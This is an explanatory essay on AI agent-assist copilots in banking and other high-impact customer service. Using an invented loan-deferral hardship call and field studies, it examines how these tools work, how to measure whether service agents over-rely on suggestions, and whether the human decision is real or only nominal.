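# AI copilots in high-impact customer service: keeping the decision with the human agent

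## How an agent-assist copilot works and who decides

Agent-assist software supports employees who deal with customers by phone, chat or message. During a conversation, it looks up information, drafts wording or proposes a next step, and shows the result to the employee, who can use it or ignore it. Vendors often sell such a tool as a "copilot". *What is agent assist?*, an introductory page from IBM (Hu and Downie, 2024), distinguishes agent assist from AI agents, which complete tasks autonomously or on a user's behalf. The terms are easy to confuse because call centres were calling their staff "agents" long before the word was applied to software. A service agent is the person who handles the customer's conversation, while an AI agent is software that converses with the customer and carries out steps itself. A copilot's output goes only to the service agent's screen.

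Banks, insurers, utilities, benefit offices and health-care providers run high-impact services, where a wrong answer can seriously affect a customer's money, health, housing, benefits or legal rights. Hu and Downie's examples include Bradesco, a Brazilian bank whose tool answers 283,000 questions a month across 62 products, and health-care administrators who use such software to verify patients' insurance. Usually, the copilot makes suggestions and the service agent decides. How much of the decision really stays with the service agent depends on what the tool shows and what the employer lets the agent do about it.

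In an invented case, a customer calls her bank because her employer has cut her hours, and she asks to defer the next two payments on a loan. She missed a payment last month. The bank used to refuse deferrals to anyone with a missed payment, but since Monday it has made an exception for customers whose income has fallen, so she qualifies. However, the copilot's card on the service agent's screen reads "Not eligible for payment deferral".

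### From the customer's words to the screen

A chat reaches the copilot as text, but a phone call must first be transcribed, which can introduce errors. *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system from Salesforce's research group handles insurance sales calls. Audio streams to a speech-recognition service, which returns provisional text and then a final version. The system uses only the final version and keeps the last 60 seconds of transcript. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, reads this transcript and checks whether the customer has asked a question about a product. It returns the question, a category such as coverage or pricing, and a confidence score.

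A model that sees only the last minute of a hardship call can miss the reason for a request. If the customer explains the cut in her hours, spends two minutes confirming her identity and only then asks for a deferral, the model receives the request without the explanation. Other designs carry more forward. In *Redefining CX with Agentic AI*, Agrawal, De Maria and colleagues (2025) describe their company's copilot, Minerva CQ, which writes short running summaries during the call and passes them to later steps. Those steps can then use facts from earlier in the call, provided the summaries include them.

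The copilot then searches the organisation's knowledge base (its articles, policies and stored answers) and the customer's record, and the language model writes an answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Salesforce's system runs a keyword search over stored questions and answers. Its model also writes a database query, and a filter checks that the query can only read data, not change it. Minerva CQ pulls the customer's record at the start of the call and, once it has inferred with enough confidence what the customer wants, triggers the matching workflow, such as a billing correction. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a similar sequence for the copilot it sells, which detects the customer's intent in calls and chats, then gives the agent proposed responses, suggested actions and links to documents.

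The copilot's answer can be no better than what its search returns. Microsoft warns users of its customer-service copilot that they are more likely to get non-factual responses without good, current knowledge articles. In *Agent Assist Safety*, a trade-press explainer, Carter (2026) describes a typical case in which a policy changes on Monday but the knowledge base is not updated until Friday, so the copilot consistently applies the old rule in between. The hardship customer has called on one of those days. Stored answers can prolong the gap. In logs from 10,000 calls, Agrawal and colleagues count about 7,000 queries that Minerva CQ answered from a cache of validated questions and answers, in under half a second instead of the five to nine seconds a fresh search takes. Each new entry is checked before it is added, but a later policy change can make it wrong.

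The language model then summarizes the retrieved material so that the agent can take it in while the customer is talking. Qiu and colleagues instruct the model to write two to four sentences, include specific numbers and note any gaps. A summary this short can leave out conditions, so that "not normally eligible after a missed payment, unless income has fallen" becomes "not eligible".

In Salesforce's system, the finished card shows the detected question, the answer, the database source and a confidence score. As Qiu and colleagues describe the pipeline, the score comes from the step that detects the question, so a high score would mean that the customer very probably asked about a product. A service agent in a hurry could easily mistake it for the chance that the answer is right.

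The developers have mostly measured speed. Qiu and colleagues timed their software on 20 questions they had designed. It answered in 2.8 seconds on average, while sales staff who searched the same database by hand took 25 to 65 seconds. The software recognised all 20 as product questions, but the team did not report checking whether its answers were correct. A language model had generated the insurance products in the database. Agrawal and colleagues compared 50 service agents using Minerva CQ with 50 working without it, over about 40,000 live calls. Calls averaged 2 minutes 55 seconds in the assisted group and 4 minutes 43 seconds in the other. The pilot's only other measures were sales conversion rates. Both teams were testing their own employer's product, and neither measured how often service agents passed on wrong answers.

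The service agent reads or skims the card, then repeats it, rewords it, looks further or ignores it. Meanwhile, the system keeps a log. In Microsoft's product, each use of the copilot creates an entry, from which the organisation can retrieve the text the tool generated and, for a drafted email, the knowledge sources behind it. Microsoft's *Use Copilot analytics report* describes the tables that hold these entries, and organisations can use those tables to build their own measures. Carter wants a fuller record, covering everything from the prompt and the retrieved sources to the service agent's action and the outcome for the customer. The outcome matters in the hardship call because, if the customer accepts the refusal and hangs up, a log that omits the outcome contains only a short call and an accepted suggestion, with no complaint.

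### Kinds of suggestion

A suggestion is anything a copilot displays for the service agent to accept, edit or ignore, but some suggestions leave the agent far less to decide than others. If the copilot shows only information, such as the date of the missed payment or the text of the deferral policy, the agent still has to work out whether the customer qualifies. A recommended outcome, such as "not eligible", already includes that conclusion. A draft reply that begins "Unfortunately you do not qualify" also recommends an outcome, but the agent may treat it as help with wording and soften the tone without reconsidering whether the customer qualifies.

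A compliance prompt reminds the service agent of a duty, such as asking about a change in income or reading out a disclosure before agreeing new terms. It governs one step of the conversation but does not determine the result. With a prepared action, the software completes the paperwork and the service agent only has to confirm it. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes software that goes further. For a product return, it retrieves the order history, calculates the refund and initiates the return on the service agent's behalf.

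Carter similarly distinguishes between outputs that inform, recommend and commit, and criticizes most tools for presenting all three in one interface, with the same button and the same visual weight. The service agent can't tell from the screen whether a card states a fact or a judgment.

Product labels are not much help in distinguishing tools that only inform the service agent from tools that draft the reply. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) sorts service platforms by how they divide the work between person and software. In "human augmentation", the person performs every step and the software only supplies information and ideas. In "human-in-command", the software writes a complete response, which a person must approve before it goes out. The paper uses Microsoft's copilot as its example of the first and Salesforce's as its example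 of the second. But Microsoft's tool also drafts chat replies for the agent to review, edit and send, and Salesforce's lets the agent send a generated reply with one click, so a person working with either draft is in much the same position. The paper also draws on the vendors' public material, which can establish that a person must approve a reply but reveals little about how carefully they consider it.

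### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages. Information acquisition gathers data, information analysis draws inferences from it, decision selection picks a course of action, and action implementation carries it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For decision selection, one tool might list every option open to the customer, while another shows a single recommendation.

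The model is still used in health care. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a scoping review of tools for checking patients' medicines, assigns gathering a medication history to the acquisition stage, spotting discrepancies to analysis, and judging what to do about each discrepancy to decision selection. A copilot's suggestions can be classified by the same stages.

| Suggestion | In the hardship call | Furthest stage it reaches | Left to the service agent |
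|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The loan record and the deferral policy | Acquisition, or analysis if the tool summarises or ranks | Interpreting the policy, choosing, acting |
| Compliance prompt | "Ask whether income has changed" | Analysis, plus the selection of one step | The outcome of the request |
| Recommended outcome | "Not eligible" | Decision selection | Accepting or rejecting it, then acting |
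| Draft reply | "Unfortunately you do not qualify" | Decision selection, plus part of implementation | Editing and sending |
| Prepared action | A completed refusal on the account, ready to confirm | Most of implementation | Confirming or cancelling |

The boundaries between stages are less sharp than they look in a table. A ranked list of documents already contains some analysis, since a busy service agent will probably open only the top one. Automating an early stage also changes the later ones. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A service agent who searched the policy by hand, which took about 40 seconds on average in the Salesforce study, might have come across the paragraph on exceptions. With a copilot, he loses that chance and gains the new task of checking an answer without having seen where it came from.

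### Measuring reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. It can lead to a commission error, in which the service agent follows a wrong suggestion and, in this case, tells the customer that she cannot defer. It can also lead to an omission error, in which the agent misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Suppose the customer had mentioned, while changing her address, that her hours were down and money was tight, but had not asked for a deferral. A detector that looks for product questions would find none, so no card would appear, and a service agent who had come to expect a card for anything important would move on.

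Accepting a wrong suggestion does not by itself prove that an agent is biased. If the tool is usually reliable and nothing on the screen or in the call contradicts it, the agent may have weighed the evidence sensibly and been unlucky. Measurement therefore starts with what agents do with suggestions and turns to their reasons later.

Two rates describe that behaviour. The over-reliance rate, a_w, is the share of wrong suggestions that service agents accept. The correct-acceptance rate, a_r, is the share of right suggestions that they accept, and a low value means under-reliance, where they reject good suggestions. Ideally, a_w is 0 and a_r is 1. Many organisations record a simpler measure, adherence, which is the share of all suggestions that service agents follow. Microsoft's *View analytics for Copilot's impact on your business* lists a measure of this type, the percentage of copilot responses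 that service agents used, among its key metrics.

If p is the share of suggestions that are right, the three quantities stand in a fixed relation:

adherence = p × a_r + (1 − p) × a_w

The single number on the left of the equation is not enough to determine the two unknowns on the right. For example, two teams might each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
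|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted, of 900 | 810 | 890 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| a_r | 90% | 98.9% |
| a_w | 90% | 10% |
| Adherence | 90% | 90% |

Team A follows nine suggestions in ten whether they are right or wrong, while Team B catches nearly every mistake, yet their supervisors see the same adherence figure of 90%. With 900 right suggestions and 100 wrong ones, that figure is compatible with any over-reliance rate. A team could reach it by accepting only the right suggestions, or by accepting all the wrong ones and 800 of the right ones.

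The difference is large at the scale of a bank. Hu and Downie report that Bradesco's tool is 95% accurate but don't explain how accuracy was measured. If this means one answer in twenty is wrong, the tool gives about 14,000 wrong answers a month. Service agents would accept about 12,700 of them at Team A's over-reliance rate and about 1,400 at Team B's.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that test how people use AI advice. Eight of them report an "agreement fraction", which is the same measure as adherence, and Raees and Papangelis object that it does not show whether the agreement was appropriate. They also note that a person may agree with wrong advice because he had already reached the same wrong answer alone. To separate these cases, participants in 20 of the 22 papers decide once before seeing the advice and again afterward. A live call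 normally has no such first answer on record, so a bank that measures a_w learns how many wrong suggestions its staff accepted but not how many of those errors the copilot caused.

Even a plain a_w requires a judgement of whether each suggestion was correct, recorded separately from whether it was used. Google Cloud's *Send feedback to Agent Assist* has separate fields for whether the software displayed a suggestion, whether the service agent clicked it, and whether it was correct. A service agent who believed an incorrect "not eligible" suggestion will mark it correct, and a_w will then miss the error, so someone else has to rate the suggestion by checking the case against the policy in force at the time. Click records can miss suggestions used during phone calls, because a service agent can read the card aloud without clicking it. a_w also doesn't measure omission errors, because a service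 agent can't accept a suggestion that never appeared.

A pooled rate can also mislead, because a team that accepts a clumsy greeting and rejects a wrongful refusal has the same a_w as a team that accepts the refusal and rejects the greeting. This is a reason to calculate the rate separately for recommended outcomes.

### What deciding otherwise would take

Decision authority is the power, information and time to choose an outcome other than the one the copilot suggests. The service agent in the hardship call may lack any of these and still be the official decision-maker.

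Three different faults can produce the same incorrect card, and the agent needs different information to catch each one. If the copilot retrieved last week's article, the article's date and a link to the current policy would expose the mistake. If it retrieved the right article but the customer's reduced hours never reached the model, he needs to see which facts the tool relied on, so that he can notice a record that still lists her as full-time. If the model dropped the exception when it shortened the rule, only the original wording helps. He also heard her explain why she was calling, which is information the copilot may not have.

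Checking takes time, and the employer decides how much time the service agent has. Minerva CQ saved 108 seconds per call in its pilot. If a bank saved the same amount, a minute spent checking the policy would use up more than half of it. A service agent whose targets already assume the saving will find that minute hard to justify.

He also needs a way to act on what he finds. If the bank's software greys out the deferral form whenever the eligibility check fails, the card's result is binding. The bank might let him grant the deferral and record his reason, or it might use permission tiers in the software to reserve that step for a specialist. In the second case he can still have real authority over the refusal, provided he can withhold it, pass the request to the hardship team and stop the next payment from falling due while the team reviews it. If his only choices are to read out "not eligible"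 or to break a rule, the people who wrote the policy and configured the copilot have already made the decision. Whether the law would count his part as a human decision is a separate question.

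## The case for AI that suggests and people who decide

The usual argument for copilots is that the software and the service agent make up for each other's gaps, provided the agent is free to ignore the software's suggestions. The copilot draws on thousands of past conversations, so it can show an agent in his second week the questions and explanations that the best agents use. The agent adds what the software may lack, such as sympathy and an awareness of why the customer called and how worried she sounds. The customer hears only what he passes on, so he can discard suggestions that are wrong. If this holds, a bank gains speed and consistency without exposing its customers to the software's mistakes.

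Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found in *Generative AI at Work* that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, and that less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. They also argue that giving agents the final say over messages makes incorrect or off-topic text less likely to reach customers. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of related research for executives, advises companies not to replace human agents entirely.

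Many of the people making this case have money at stake. AWS, Microsoft and Salesforce sell tools built on this division of labour. Employers can save on wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly estimate that the company they studied could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours. The researchers have ties too. The 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues has a notice that at least one author had disclosed potentially relevant relationships, and they studied the tool in partnership with the firm that sells it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which employs two of the six authors.

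### More issues resolved per hour

The company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study sells business software to small American firms. Its service agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions in chats that last about 40 minutes. The data cover 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom worked with the copilot. The company introduced the copilot mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

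The vendor fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT models on the company's past conversations. Each conversation was labeled with its outcome and whether the company considered the agent a top performer, so the model could learn habits that are hard to write into a manual, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis. The tool showed agents draft replies and links to internal documents, but offered nothing when it had too little training data for the situation.

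Agents did not get access at random, because the vendor could train only small groups at a time and managers staggered each team's sessions so that someone was always available to answer chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change after receiving the tool with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it, adjusting for length of service. Managers might have sent their weakest or strongest people first, so the researchers also ran the analysis using the date on which an agent's team first got access, and the estimated gain was larger. A randomised pilot gave similar results to the main analysis, but only 22 agents in it received the tool, and the researchers could not identify its original control group.

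Before the tool arrived, the agents who later received it resolved 1.97 issues an hour. Access added 0.30, or 15%. A simple identity helps to show where the gain came from:

issues resolved per hour = chats handled per hour × share of chats resolved

Agents started at about 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or about 1.97 an hour. Access to the AI copilot raised the number of chats by 0.37 an hour, which at the same resolution rate adds 0.30 resolved chats. Faster handling, including working on more chats at once, therefore accounts for roughly the whole gain in resolved chats per hour. The share of chats resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

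The tool's effects differed widely between agents, which the averages don't show. Agents in the lowest fifth for skill, ranked on speed, resolution and satisfaction together, resolved 36% more issues an hour with the tool. Those in the highest fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. New agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

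This pattern fits the claim that suggestions spread good practice, and the wording of the chats supports it too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar low- and high-skilled agents' messages were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The score stayed around 0.55 without the tool and rose to 0.61 with it, and the low-skilled agents changed their wording most. Customers may have brought different problems in the later period, so the researchers treat this result as suggestive.

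The time saved also depended on how common the problem was. The tool shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, payroll and account access, by 14% on moderately rare topics, and by 11% on the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common requests such as password resets, and the model may have had too few examples of the rarest requests to learn from.

### Following suggestions and learning from them

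Agents used this freedom and followed an average of 38% of suggestions. The middle half of the monthly figures ranged from 23% to 50%. The vendor counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, so these figures include some replies that agents would have written anyway.

Agents who followed more suggestions had larger productivity gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped agents by how often they followed suggestions in the first month and found a gain of about 10% in the lowest fifth and close to 25% in the highest. Following suggestions may have caused the difference, but the agents who stood to benefit most may also have been the most willing to follow them. Agents followed suggestions more often over time, especially experienced agents who had been sceptical at first.

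Outages in the vendor's system, which lasted minutes or hours, let the researchers test whether agents had learned from the AI's suggestions or only repeated them. In normal operation, 30–40% of chats had no suggestions. In one outage, which began when an engineer's load test crashed the system, the share rose to nearly 100%. Agents still finished chats faster during outages than they had before they started using the tool. The improvement grew with exposure, from slight after one month to clear after three. Agents who had followed suggestions closely from the start improved, while those who had often ignored them did not.

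So agents seem to have learned something they could use unaided, which counts in the copilot's favour. What they learned is less certain. Outages were rare and may have coincided with different kinds of chat, and the data recorded only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. An agent can become faster by learning to ask better diagnostic questions or by learning to close conversations sooner.

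### The trial at Alibaba

Alibaba's trial provides cleaner evidence because the company assigned the tool at random. It selected 5,940 service agents with less than a year's experience on Taobao, its shopping platform, and gave a drafting assistant to 2,895 of them for four weeks from 23 January 2024. The agents handled refunds, returns, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees, often in two or three chats at once. At the start of a chat, the assistant proposed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a next step, for example that an exchange was under way and the agent could offer to speed it up. The agent could send the text with one click, edit it first or write something else.

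Agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats and wrote their own replies in the rest. When they used a suggestion, they sent it unedited about four-fifths of the time. Nearly 18% of agents with access never used the assistant.

Because so many ignored it, Ni and colleagues report two effects. The effect of access compares everyone who had the tool with everyone who did not. The effect of use is harder to find, because weaker agents used the assistant more, and a direct comparison of users with non-users would mix the tool's effect with theirs. The researchers instead divide the effect of access by the amount of use that access produced. For customer ratings, access raised the average by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and raised usage by 0.228, or about 23 percentage points:

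0.042 ÷ 0.228 ≈ 0.18 points for a move from no use to use in every chat

This method assumes that the tool had no effect on agents who never used it. Those agents showed no detectable change, which supports the assumption.

| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.2% |
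| Customer rating | 3.46 of 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers rating 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Retrials within three days | 38% | none detected | none detected |

Chats became a little shorter and customers a little happier, but just as many came back with the same problem. The trial was large enough that an average effect of access to the assistant on the rate of repeat contacts much larger than half a percentage point, in either direction, would be hard to reconcile with the data. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's operating procedures, which fixed what agents could offer and did not change during the trial, so the assistant helped agents explain the available remedies sooner without giving them any new ones. Likewise, a well-phrased suggestion would not help the hardship customer if the bank's software had greyed out the deferral form.

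### Why the best agents may do worse

The trial also found that access worsened results for the highest-rated agents. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their ratings before the trial, and estimate that access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the highest. The retrial rate among the highest-rated agents' customers rose by 0.9 percentage points.

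These estimates need more caution than the averages. Agents with unusually low ratings one month tend to do better the next, and those with unusually high ratings tend to do worse, whatever software they use. Among agents with the assistant, the lowest fifth's average rating rose by 0.80, almost exactly the effect the paper attributes to access. The highest fifth's average fell by 0.16, which is more than half of the estimated harm. The regressions adjust for each agent's usual level and for each day, but the published tables list no separate adjustment for how each fifth's ratings would have changed without the assistant. This movement back toward the average may explain part of the apparent levelling. It would explain the rise in retrials less directly, since the researchers did not use retrials to sort the agents.

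Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same kind of drift in their data and saw no strong sign of it, but they did find small declines in quality among the best agents at the software company. They suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The best agents' adherence to the suggestions rose as quickly as everyone else's, even though their quality fell on some measures, and the researchers allow that these agents may have relied on the tool too much.

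Ni and colleagues prefer a workflow explanation of the Alibaba results, in which help with opening one chat led highly rated agents to open others and lose track of the first. When these agents used the assistant, they spent an estimated 24% more time away in other chats, though the statistical evidence for this figure is weak. Their replies slowed later in the conversation, when the assistant no longer offered suggestions, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. About half of their switches led to the opening stage of another chat, but the same was true of agents in the middle groups, so this does little to support the explanation.

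The researchers found less support for over-reliance. The highest-rated fifth of agents used suggestions in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated fifth, and in a later survey high performers were more doubtful about the quality of the suggestions. All the agents in the trial were fairly new, and its "top performers" had done well in their first months, so the result may not apply to a specialist with ten years in a hardship team.

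### Who supplies the empathy and the context

Evidence from live chats complicates the ideal division of labour, in which the copilot retrieves facts and the person provides warmth. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied a company that switched on AI-written reply suggestions for its agents on different dates in 2021. The experiment covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year. The researchers found no sign that an agent's experience, speed or workload predicted the date of access, although their check could miss moderate differences in a group this small.

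With AI suggestions, agents answered 22% faster and sent more messages. A language model scored those messages for empathy, information and solutions, and empathy rose most, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, so the software was supplying some of the warmth. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the vendor had also trained its model to favour empathetic replies, and customers' messages became markedly more positive after agents received it. Customers may welcome kind words whoever drafted them. But if the copilot provides both the facts and the sympathy, the agent's distinctive contribution is what he knows about this customer and what he can do for her.

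Zhang and Narayandas found that suggestions improved the mood of customers who wanted to cancel a subscription, because agents could ask why and offer alternatives. With repeat complaints, agents replied faster but customers' mood hardly improved. Those complaints were about recurring faults, such as failed deliveries, that a kinder message could not fix. After a chatbot had failed to help, a very quick reply from a person could even backfire, because customers suspected they were still talking to a machine.

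Less experienced agents again gained most. In a separate analysis, customer mood improved clearly for agents with less than about six months' service, while the smaller improvement for longer-serving agents was not statistically significant. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a field study by Zhang and Narayandas at a meal delivery company, found that AI improved the agents' own mood if they worked only in chat but worsened it if they also worked in other channels. An insurer whose staff move between chats and phone calls could see their mood worsen too.

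Agents get most of their context from the customer, but when agents in Alibaba's trial used the assistant, customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and gave more brief replies such as "yes" and "okay". Ni and colleagues interpret this as less work for the customer, which is reasonable for a parcel problem. In the hardship call, however, the agent needs to know that the customer's hours were cut to see that the card is wrong. If a confident opening suggestion leads her to answer "okay" before she has explained this, the agent has less reason to question the card. The trial did not test such a case, but it shows that a copilot can change what the customer says as well as what the agent says.

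### Did discretion filter out the errors?

The most important claim for high-impact service is that people discard wrong suggestions, and these studies provide the least evidence for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the agents' final say as a reason to expect fewer errors, but they did not count how many wrong suggestions the agents rejected. The 38% adherence figure does not show this either, because it combines right and wrong suggestions. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that agents may be right to ignore so many suggestions because the tool can be wrong, but their data cannot confirm this.

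Speed and customer ratings can't replace checking whether decisions are correct, because a wrong refusal that is quick and polite can score well on both. Repeat contacts are a better measure, but they miss customers who believe the wrong answer and give up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. They interpret this as greater confidence in the agent, which is probably right for technical support. But for a customer who has been wrongly refused, asking for a manager may be the last chance to have the decision reviewed.

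Ni and colleagues offer a rough measure of how much agents filtered suggestions. They inferred which type of problem each suggestion addressed and compared it with the type the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that did not, so they were only slightly more selective about mismatched suggestions. Combined with the overall usage rate, these figures imply that about 35% of all suggestions were mismatched, as were about 31% of the ones agents used.

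Matching is an imperfect measure of whether a suggestion was right. Many mismatched suggestions were harmless generalities such as "How may I help you?", and a matching one could still propose the wrong remedy. An agent who accepted a mistaken diagnosis might also record it as the true problem, which would turn an error into a match. The measure can't establish how often agents over-relied on suggestions, but it gives no sign that they were filtering strongly. The highest-rated agents did not clearly filter better either. The gap in usage between matching and mismatched suggestions was 4.2 percentage points for the highest-rated fifth and 3.4 for the lowest, although the highest-rated group seldom used suggestions, which makes its gap proportionally larger.

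Agents also decided quickly, with each group averaging between six and eight seconds to accept or reject a suggestion. That is enough time to notice a reply about shipping when the customer has asked about a refund, but not to open a policy and read the exceptions, given that sales staff in the Salesforce test needed at least 25 seconds to search a database by hand. In Alibaba's survey, two-thirds of the agents said they tended to follow the assistant at busy times. In the chat records, however, usage was slightly lower when agents had more chats open, so the survey may be a better record of what agents remember than of what they did.

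Research outside customer service gives another reason for doubt. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments in which, on average, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone or the best human decision-makers. Their own results show that a copilot can still raise output in a real workplace. Finding out whether people catch its mistakes requires separate studies that plant or identify wrong suggestions.

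### From refunds to hardship

None of these workplaces was a high-impact service in the relevant sense. The software company's agents answered questions about payroll and tax, where a mistake can cost a small business money, but they were explaining how to use a program. At Alibaba, usually only the price of an order was at stake. In both places, customers would also notice many errors themselves, because they could see that the program still didn't work or that the refund hadn't arrived. The hardship customer doesn't know that the policy has an exception, so she can't tell a wrong refusal from a correct one.

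The rules in a regulated service may also change more often than the product in the software study, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as fairly stable. They point out that where things change quickly, a tool trained on old conversations may promote outdated practice. The learning they observed during outages could then work against the customer. An agent who has learned from months of suggestions to refuse customers with a missed payment may keep refusing them after the rule changes, even when the copilot is down.

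Faster work can also reduce the discretion that the argument depends on. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. The company usually based these bonuses on chats per hour and the share of chats resolved. The managers thought the tool had probably raised bonuses at first, but they also said it was common practice to adjust the targets once too many agents were meeting them.

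## The case that the human decision is often nominal

Sceptics of copilots accept that the tools speed up work but doubt that the person with the final say is really deciding. They argue that people are poor at monitoring a system that is nearly always right, and that service agents have little time to check it anyway. Agents also face more trouble for departing from a suggestion than for following it. In the sceptics' view, agents therefore go along with the tool, and their employer has someone to blame for decisions they had little power to change.

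The main sources for this argument are about work other than customer service. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the operators of automated industrial plants. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving a nuclear plant, an airliner and a self-driving car. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee software used by courts, police and welfare agencies. Some of their points apply to contact centres better than others.

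### Watching a tool that is usually right

Bainbridge argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and expect him to monitor the automated ones. She cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Some plants make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

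A service agent is talking to a customer while new cards appear, so the half-hour limit on watching an unchanging dial does not apply directly. Bainbridge also observes that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, which is more relevant here. She recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, but a copilot's wrong cards have the same layout and fluent wording as its right ones.

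Bainbridge's best-known irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She calls this check "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations at its speed, so he can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company thought his judgement inadequate to begin with, it is unclear why his view should prevail.

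That description suits a fraud score calculated from hundreds of variables better than it suits the hardship call. The deferral rule fits in a sentence, and the service agent has heard the customer explain that her employer cut her hours. He can check the software's recommendation himself if he knows that the rule changed on Monday.

Whether an agent knows depends partly on how he learned the job. Bainbridge argues that people acquire working knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that what they learn in a classroom does not last without practice. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A bank that introduces a copilot now may still employ agents who used to search the policies by hand, but in a few years most of its agents may never have done so.

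Scripts add to the difficulty. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. A bank does much the same if it grades agents for months on how closely they follow approved wording, then expects them to recognise the one call where that wording is wrong.

### Too little time to check

Checking a computer takes work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, found a similar burden in interviews with 13 service agents at a Chinese power company's call centre. Some of the researchers work for a power company.

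The assistant there transcribes calls and fills in forms. Agents valued the transcripts, and when one agent's headset failed, he read them to keep serving a customer. The forms were more trouble. The address in a form determines which supply unit the system assigns, and a team leader said accepting the defaults would cause many errors. Correcting an address took several steps in a pop-up window. The team leader also found that trimming the assistant's text could take longer than typing a short description.

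These agents did check, which counts against any claim that people always defer to software. But they often met mistakes they could recognise, such as broken-up phone numbers and misheard words. A copilot that is right 95% of the time gives its users less reason to look for errors and less practice at finding them, so the sceptics' concern may become more serious as the tools improve. Qin and colleagues did not analyse system logs, so their study can't show how many errors the agents let through.

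In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give lack of time as one reason that even skilled professionals accept plausible mistakes. Contact centres closely limit agents' time. If an employer sets a target for average handling time, every policy check counts against the agent's figures. An agent with three chats open who spends a minute reading a policy keeps two other customers waiting. This pressure may explain why the agents in Alibaba's trial took only six to eight seconds over each suggestion.

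American and Korean unions say AI has made working conditions worse. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) surveyed nearly 3,000 call-centre members in 2023, and most felt that AI tools had sped up work and expanded monitoring and discipline, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA Local Vice President Gives Powerful Testimony in Congressional AI Hearing*. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers in autumn 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *S. Korea* that 60.8% said conditions had worsened with AI, and only 1.5% said managers and workers had consulted each other about introducing it. The workers also reported that customer complaints had risen from about 8.6 a day to 10.1.

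Neither survey isolates copilots. The CWA survey also covers tools for scheduling and performance evaluation, and the Korean survey includes workplaces with no AI. Service agents asked specifically about suggestions were more positive. In Ni and colleagues' survey at Alibaba, 71% agreed that the suggestions helped their work. Both findings can be true, since suggestions can help on most calls even if agents lack the time to question the wrong ones.

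### What an override costs the service agent

In the hardship call, the card is wrong and the customer qualifies, but the service agent has to choose without knowing which column of this table applies.

| | If the card is wrong | If the card is right |
|---|---|---|
| He follows it | The customer loses a deferral she was entitled to. The log contains a short call and an accepted suggestion. | The customer gets a correct refusal, and nobody has a reason to look into it. |
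| He overrides it | The customer gets her deferral. He has a longer call and an exception to justify. | The customer gets a deferral that the policy forbids, and his name is on it. |

If the agent follows the wrong card, probably nobody will blame him, because the customer doesn't know about the exception. If she finds out and complains, he can say that he relied on the bank's own tool, and the bank can reply that the tool only makes suggestions and that he had the final say. If he overrides a correct card, he can't blame the tool, because he alone decided to depart from it.

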